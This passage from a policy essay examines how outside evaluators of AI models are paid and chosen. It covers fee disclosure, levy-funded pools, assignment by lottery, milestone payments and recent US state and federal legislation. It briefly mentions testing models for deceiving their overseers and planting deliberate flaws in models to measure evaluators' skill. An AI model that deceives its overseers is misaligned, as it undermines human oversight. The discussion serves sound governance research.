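The last entry would do most to change developers' behaviour. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a starting estimate of 30%, the record lists three honest evaluations but the developer has published only one, which is favourable. Most readers would assume that the other two were unfavourable, which would put the chance of a flaw at 85.9%. A developer whose other two reports were also favourable would therefore be foolish to withhold them. If one of the three was unfavourable, publishing them all would put the chance at 14.5%, about half the original estimate, so a developer with mixed results has less to fear from this entry than it might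 expect.

### Secrecy, paperwork and security

Evaluators don't want competitors to know their prices, and developers don't want evaluators to know what they paid others. These are reasonable objections to publishing exact sums, but publishing ranges would partly address them if the ranges were for the right quantity.

If an evaluator earns $10 million a year and discloses a fee of "$1 million to $2 million" from one developer, that developer provides between 10% and 20% of its income, and a reader can't tell whether the share exceeds the auditors' 15% limit. It would be better to disclose the share in bands, such as under 10%, 10% to 15%, 15% to 30%, and over 30%. The two hypothetical evaluators that each received $1 million would then fall in the lowest and highest bands, at 5% and 50%. A rival who knew that the larger one earned $20 million could work out only that the fee was under $2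 million.

Ranges are no use for the other entries. A developer either can or can't block a report. If it gave the number of commissioned evaluations as "one to three" and had published only its best report, the chance of a flaw would be anywhere from 8.7% to 17.3%. A competitor would learn very little from the exact number.

Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason for hiding terms that are the same for everyone. The AI developer Thinking Machines offers researchers up to six months of model access and support, and its *Safety Research Grants* page links to the complete terms. Anthropic publishes the official rules for its AI for Science programme. Before applying, researchers can read there that Anthropic may already have developed or commissioned something similar to their proposal, and that they waive any claims over the resemblance.

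If a contract is too sensitive to publish, a third party could read it in confidence and publish a short statement, for example that the developer has no right to block the report and that the fee is under 10% of the evaluator's income. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar practice in mergers, where "clean teams" see confidential information but take no part in decisions it could influence. An accounting firm could probably confirm most of the record this way. The developer might have to pay the firm, which raises the same conflict of interest, but the firm would have less room for leniency in reading a clause than an evaluator has in judging whether a risk is low.

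A confidential check works less well for unpublished evaluations, because the developer could show the checker three contracts and withhold a fourth. The checker would need records that the developer keeps for other reasons, such as its payments and its list of outsiders with accounts on unreleased models. Suppose 60 outside teams had such accounts, and three of them did evaluations that the developer never declared. A checker who investigated 20 accounts at random would find at least one of the three about 71% of the time. A developer that valued its reputation probably wouldn't take that risk. For the highest level of audit, Brundage and colleagues propose similar methods, including random sampling of logs, to find out whether a company has withheld something. They also think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors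 do.

A confidential check could not show whether an evaluator had softened its wording in the hope of more work. It would show readers how strong the temptation was, but they would still have to judge the report.

Disclosure would take developers little work, since they already know most of the answers. System cards cite a little over two outside evaluations on average, so nine entries per evaluation would add about 20 lines to a document that can run to a hundred pages.

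Small evaluators have a better case for disclosing less. A doctoral student with a $20,000 grant shouldn't have to hire an accountant, and a group of four people may not want to publish their former employers. For small sums, the record could list only the payer, the publication clause and any other ties. The threshold would have to apply to everything a developer pays one evaluator in a year, or a developer could split a large contract into small ones. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising and combining personal details, so a report could state that two of its six authors used to work for the developer without saying which two.

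Security is the strongest objection to publishing evaluations in full, but it hardly affects disclosure of the payment and terms. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes maximum transparency as the default, so that others can judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. It still allows some information to be withheld. The UK AI Security Institute's summary gives the examples of test data on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help criminals, or could spoil the test if they ended up in a model's training data.

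Hardly any of the nine entries would contain sensitive information. Naming the evaluator before a model's release might attract thieves, and a precise description of the scope could reveal a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed. The developer could avoid both problems by filing a dated entry with the third body at the start and publishing it on release. Some models are never released, so the delay would also need a limit, perhaps a year.

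### Four programmes and what they disclosed

Anthropic's 2024 call for evaluations and the FrontierMath contract came before most of these standards. Two later grant programmes, on how chatbots affect mental health, show whether developers have since become more open.

OpenAI announced the first of them in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), the company would award up to $2 million in all, and a panel of its own researchers and experts would review the applications. It wanted datasets, evaluations, scoring guides or insights that could inform its own safety work and the wider field. By late January 2026 it had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the successful applicants, but its update did not include their names or number.

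Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, report that OpenAI's grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, so $2 million would pay for 20 to 400 projects. They compare this with the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024. They argue that studies this small will be inconclusive, and that inconclusive research helps a company that wants to avoid liability. They also object that OpenAI withheld its records of how people use ChatGPT, which they consider the most useful resource.

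Their argument is strongest for studies that try to measure harm to patients, which need large samples and clinical staff. It is weaker for some of the work OpenAI asked for, such as research on the slang people use to discuss mental health, which a small team could do well for $100,000. Still, a small payment isn't always reassuring, because an evaluator with a $5,000 grant has almost no financial reason to please the funder but may not be able to afford a study that could embarrass it.

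In 2026, Anthropic announced a $5 million programme on users' wellbeing that offers grantees money, access to its models and technical support. Anthropic writes that grantees will "work fully independently" and publish their evaluations as open-source projects that any developer can use. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, reports that grants are typically $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the programme could fund three to ten teams. Vota also reports that Anthropic will not veto or embargo findings, and that grantees must disclose the funding in everything they produce.

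Anthropic's announcement and its guidance for applicants contain none of these additional terms, so for now the evidence for them is Vota's article. Readers should check the application form or, better, a signed grant agreement before relying on them.

The table applies the record to all four cases. The individual grant sizes for the two later programmes and the wellbeing programme's publication terms come from reports by Matias and Epps and Vota.

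| Entry | Anthropic initiative, 2024 | FrontierMath at launch, 2024 | OpenAI mental-health grants, 2025 | Anthropic wellbeing grants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Anthropic | Not named | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Sum | Not given | Not given | Up to $2 million in all; $5,000 to $100,000 each | $5 million in all; typically $500,000 to $1.5 million each |
| Share of recipient's income | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
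| Support in kind | Advice from Anthropic's experts | Not given | None in the main announcement | Model access and technical support |
| Who chose the scope | Anthropic set priorities, applicants proposed tests | Not given | OpenAI set the theme and its panel reviewed proposals | Anthropic set the theme and published guidance, applicants propose tests |
| Ownership and data | Grantees may distribute and sell their work | Not given | None in the main announcement | Open source |
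| Publication clause | No clause on vetoes in the announcement | Not given | None in the main announcement | No veto or embargo |
| Redactions | Not mentioned | Not given | None in the main announcement | Not mentioned |
| Other ties | No recipients named | Impossible to judge without a named payer | No recipients named | Recipients not yet announced |
| Other commissioned work | No list | No list | No list | No list yet |

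FrontierMath does worst because almost every entry was blank at launch. But its contract included good terms, such as Epoch AI's right to publish any company's results, and Epoch AI would have looked better if it had been free to disclose all the terms.

The entry on ownership in Anthropic's 2024 column comes from the application page, not the announcement. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the page's statement that developers of evaluations could "disseminate and/or commercialize their work". This is a generous term, and an evaluator that can sell its test to others depends less on Anthropic. But an outsider can easily miss such a term when a funder spreads its terms over several pages.

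The wellbeing programme has disclosed the most. Outsiders cannot check a phrase like "fully independently", so they would need the grant agreement to see whether Anthropic may veto or embargo findings. The open-source rule also helps, because sceptics can rerun the tests on Claude and its rivals. A complete record would also show whether Anthropic's staff saw the questions before publication, since they may give technical advice while the grantees are building the tests.

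Larger grants make better studies possible, but they also make recipients more financially dependent on the funder. A clinical research group that raises $1 million a year elsewhere would get half its income from Anthropic if it won a one-year, $1 million grant. The terms Vota reports would protect the group's freedom to publish but wouldn't reduce that dependence, so the share of its income that comes from Anthropic should be disclosed even though the total budget is public.

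Anthropic also influences the work through its advice on method. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it asks applicants to count both harmful answers and needless refusals to help. Many clinicians would agree, since a chatbot that refuses to talk to a distressed person can also do harm. But a company that sells a chatbot benefits from a test that penalises excessive caution, and an applicant who wanted to study only harmful answers might have a poorer chance of funding. Other advice works against Anthropic's interest, such as its warning against letting a model grade itself or related models, which would rule out using Claude to grade Claude. Because Anthropic has published the guidance, critics can object to it in detail.

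Requiring researchers to disclose their funding may affect who takes part in their studies. Matias and Epps write that, in their own projects, grieving families who blamed technology companies for a death refused to talk to scientists who took money from those companies. A grantee who disclosed Anthropic's funding might therefore lose the participants who knew most about the harm. Hiding the funding would be worse, because it would deceive them. But even an honest study could understate the harm if those people stayed out of it, so readers should look at who declined to take part.

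Anthropic was due to tell applicants by 5 October 2026 whether it wanted a full proposal, so it is too early to fault Anthropic for not listing recipients. OpenAI has less excuse, because it chose its grantees in January. Both companies could fill most of the remaining gaps by publishing each recipient's name, the sum and the publication clause. Readers can test part of Vota's account when the first wellbeing evaluations appear, since each should name Anthropic as the funder.

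## Paying evaluators without letting the developer choose them

A developer could fully complete such a record and still be the evaluator's biggest client. Readers would know roughly how much to discount the report, but the evaluator would have the same reason to be lenient. The coin-jar experiments also showed that readers discount too little. In Gujarat, by contrast, audit reports became more accurate under a system in which plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

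Kalkar and colleagues make the same argument using the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. If one rating agency refused to give a bank's securities the top grade, the bank went to another that would. Publishing the agencies' fees would not have stopped a bank from taking its business elsewhere.

Some critics of the current arrangements would still allow direct payment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes an open letter from more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. The researchers asked that evaluators have no other significant business with developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. A developer could meet both conditions while paying an evaluator a flat fee, though Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would breach the first.

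Anthropic has said that pooled or government money should eventually replace its direct payments to Accenture, so it accepts much of the argument against its own arrangement. The Tribune traces that position to a policy framework the company published in June, three months earlier. Anthropic gives up little by agreeing until someone builds the alternative. But a developer with a sound model would benefit from the alternative, because nobody could suspect it of choosing a lenient evaluator if it had no choice of evaluator.

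### A levy paid into a separate fund

Kalkar and colleagues published a detailed design for a compulsory fund in November 2026. The evaluators would be independent verification organisations, meaning outside bodies with a licence to check AI systems against set criteria. The money would pass through these steps:

1. A law requires developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their models are likely to need and how difficult it is.
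2. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify, and for what kind of work.
3. A fund administrator, which sits within the oversight body but has separate governance, invites qualified evaluators to bid. Each bid is a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms picks the winner, comparing prices only among bids that are technically good enough.
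5. The administrator pays the evaluator in stages. It doesn't see the findings, so it can't reward a verdict it likes.

The developer may object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't name a replacement. Neither developers nor evaluators help govern the fund. Part of the money goes into a reserve for repeating evaluations and responding to incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto that work. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, investigators could draw on the reserve instead of working unpaid.

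The public might learn less under this design than it does from some evaluators today, because only the developer and the oversight body would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a structured statement of its scope, result and limits. METR explains the reasoning behind each criticism in its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a fund could require evaluators to publish that much detail as a condition of payment.

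Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler, voluntary fund in 2025. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. They estimated that a top company would pay $10 million to $50 million, which is close to what large listed companies pay their auditors. That looks small next to the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture, although that figure covers more than fees.

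Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy, because a developer that rents its computers has little of it. The spending measure in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, would work better. The bill uses it to determine which developers the law covers, and it includes what they spend on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not their accountants treat the money as capital. At the 0.05% rate, a developer that spent $10 billion over three years, the bill's threshold for the largest companies, would owe $5 million.

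A contributor to a voluntary fund can stop paying after a bad report. An irrevocable trust at least prevents it from taking back what it has already paid. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into such a trust to support the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

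Compulsory levies have precedents, but most do less than an AI fund would. American listed companies must pay for the board that oversees their auditors, yet they still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees that support the regulator's review of their trials, but they still pay for many of the trials, which is where the sponsorship effect in medicine arises. The closest match is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent expert's review of a financial firm, appoint the expert and make the firm pay.

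Developers could also gain influence over the fund itself. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would probably start the fund sooner, but it would give developers an early say over the rules. Kalkar and colleagues would keep developers out of governance and rely on a law instead, but developers could lobby to weaken that law.

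Evaluators would also have a new payer to please. Kalkar and colleagues want new contracts to reflect the oversight body's reviews of each evaluator's past work, which is a sensible way to reward quality. But if developers won over the oversight body, it could give harsh evaluators poor reviews and cause them to lose work, even though the administrator had never seen their findings.

### Assignment by a committee or by lot

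A lottery is the simplest way to stop anyone from steering an evaluation to a friendly firm. It suited Gujarat because any competent auditor could take the same readings at the same chimney. AI evaluators are less interchangeable, since a group that can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon may know little about testing whether it deceives its overseers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a committee to match evaluators to the work, with rotation or competition where several qualify. Choosing among the qualified evaluators by lottery would give the committee less opportunity to favour one of them.

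A lottery needs several qualified evaluators, and there may not be several. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and heavily overlapping with developers' staff and contractors. If three organisations can do a job and one of them has just hired from the developer, only two are left for the lottery. Koivula and Tlaie also propose requiring evaluators to stop working with a developer after a set period, as auditors of British listed companies must. That would prevent close relationships from forming, but it would remove an evaluator just when it understood the developer's systems well.

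An assigned evaluator may also be less skilled than the one the developer would have hired. In the earlier example, an evaluator who hopes for more work and catches 70% of flaws leaves a 12.5% chance of a flaw after a favourable report. A fully independent evaluator who catches only 60% leaves a 16% chance. Assignment therefore improves the evidence only if the pool is good enough. The fund in Kalkar and colleagues' design sets aside grants for training and new entrants, but those grants would take years to produce experienced evaluators.

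### Fixed fees paid at milestones

Under the same design, the evaluator receives instalments when it finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect, and submits its report. The administrator may refuse payment only if the evaluator's staff lacked the right certificates or departed from the approved plan without documenting and justifying the change. This would prevent a client from withholding the fee until it "accepts" the report. Evaluators would also get no bonus for finding more failures.

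Under a fixed fee, however, an evaluator earns the same for doing less. Paying it to follow a plan also gives it little reason to investigate unexpected findings. METR and Redwood received a fuller set of transcripts from OpenAI only on a third visit that nobody had planned at the start. The oversight body could approve a larger scope and budget partway through, but each request takes time that an evaluator may not have before a release.

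Someone therefore has to check the evaluators' work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body examine a random selection of evaluations, along with those that have the most serious consequences or attract credible complaints, and that evaluators whose conclusions are unsupported redo the analysis at their own expense. They also suggest testing evaluators' skill by hiding simulated cases in their routine work. For AI, that might mean giving an evaluator a model with a deliberately planted flaw. This would be expensive, but it could measure detection rates, for which the examples in earlier sections use invented numbers.

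### Public institutes and donors

A government can use taxes to pay for evaluation or set up an institute to do it. The economic case is clearest for building tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a valid benchmark benefits everyone who relies on its scores, while the organisation that builds it recovers only a fraction of that benefit. The builder stops spending when another dollar would bring it no more than a dollar in return, even if the public would gain from more spending. If, for example, the total benefit grew with the square root of the money spent, a builder that recovered half of the benefit would spend only a quarter of the ideal amount.

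Good tests also cost more as models improve, because only very difficult questions still separate the best models and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang want sustained public or quasi-public money for this work, with secret questions but published procedures and independent governance. Public money on those terms might have improved FrontierMath, where keeping the questions private hid many errors and the sponsor had most of the answers. Anthropic's *Charting a Path to AI Accountability* also calls for more funding for evaluation research, especially from government agencies.

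Public bodies face political rather than commercial pressure. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a damning report on one of its own, and it can cut the budget of the institute that wrote it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the oversight body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. The FRONTIER Act would instead give an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce the power to license evaluators and revoke their licences.

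Donors can move faster than governments. They have given METR enough support to refuse all money from developers, which no levy has yet done for any evaluator. But Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that needs to grow. It can also leave an evaluator reliant on a single donor, as Epoch AI is on Coefficient Giving, and the donor's priorities then influence which risks get attention.

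Critics can also use the donors' connections to question the findings. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. But some of METR's reports on Anthropic have been critical. A fund that pooled money from many donors, which Koivula and Tlaie would allow, would make such doubts about independence harder to sustain.

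### Access that developers still control

An evaluator funded entirely by a fund, a government or donors still needs the developer to give it access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about limits on access.

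Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, economic and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. These are good conditions, but Anthropic decides who meets them and has already made exceptions. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and it is hard to see how Faculty can be economically independent of a company that pays it.

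Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list the information it needs, the oversight body check that the request is proportionate, and a neutral arbitrator make a binding decision if the developer refuses. The developer could propose an alternative, as online platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act when they receive requests to share data with researchers.

They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer can't get a favourable result by withholding information. Evaluators could adopt that rule without waiting for legislation, if their contracts let them publish the finding.

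### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Starting in 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

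Illinois's AI safety act still lets the developer choose the auditor, since it requires developers to retain the auditor themselves, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but that the act names no body to approve them. An auditor the developer hires can hardly be independent in the sense of receiving no money from it, so much will depend on how strictly the attorney general interprets "financially independent".

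California took nearly the opposite approach in September 2026. Under SB 813, evaluators can apply to a state agency for official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois will require developers to hire an evaluator but won't have a list of vetted ones, and either state could add the provision it lacks.

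Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable to them. An evaluator known for strictness might attract few volunteers.

The US House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July 2026, according to *US HB9925* (2026) on LegiScan, a legislative tracking site. The bill would create two separate checks. Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, says licensed verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, while an auditor would certify that a developer had followed its own framework.

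The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, as long as neither had a financial interest in the other. This condition would rule out shareholdings but not dependence on fees. Licensed verifiers would face stricter conditions, since they would have to show their independence from the AI industry as a whole and could lose their licences if they lost that independence.

Verifiers could also lose their licences if a model they had verified lacked the required protection against catastrophic risk. A verifier could defend itself by showing that it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. Few rules in this field give evaluators such a strong reason to report problems, although the threat works only if someone discovers the failure. By contrast, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would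 protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct.

The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act specifies when developers need an independent assessment, and under it evaluators should get free access. In the month the Code appeared, Koivula and Tlaie proposed their fund because they saw growing demand for assessments and no suitable way to pay for them.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of the money. It would direct the government to write rules requiring licensed verifiers to report their funding sources and revenue. A regulator could use those reports to work out how financially dependent an evaluator is, but the provision does not guarantee that the public would see them. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois act as setting rules for publishing audit results and does not mention the auditor's fee or contract. The act also exempts some information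 from the state's freedom of information law, which could make it harder for a journalist to get such details from the government.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, which makes it weaker than any of these laws. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations, and warn that it could make independent verification less meaningful. A company could satisfy its pledge to work with an outside evaluator through an arrangement it designed itself, as OpenAI has claimed to do with its four pilots.
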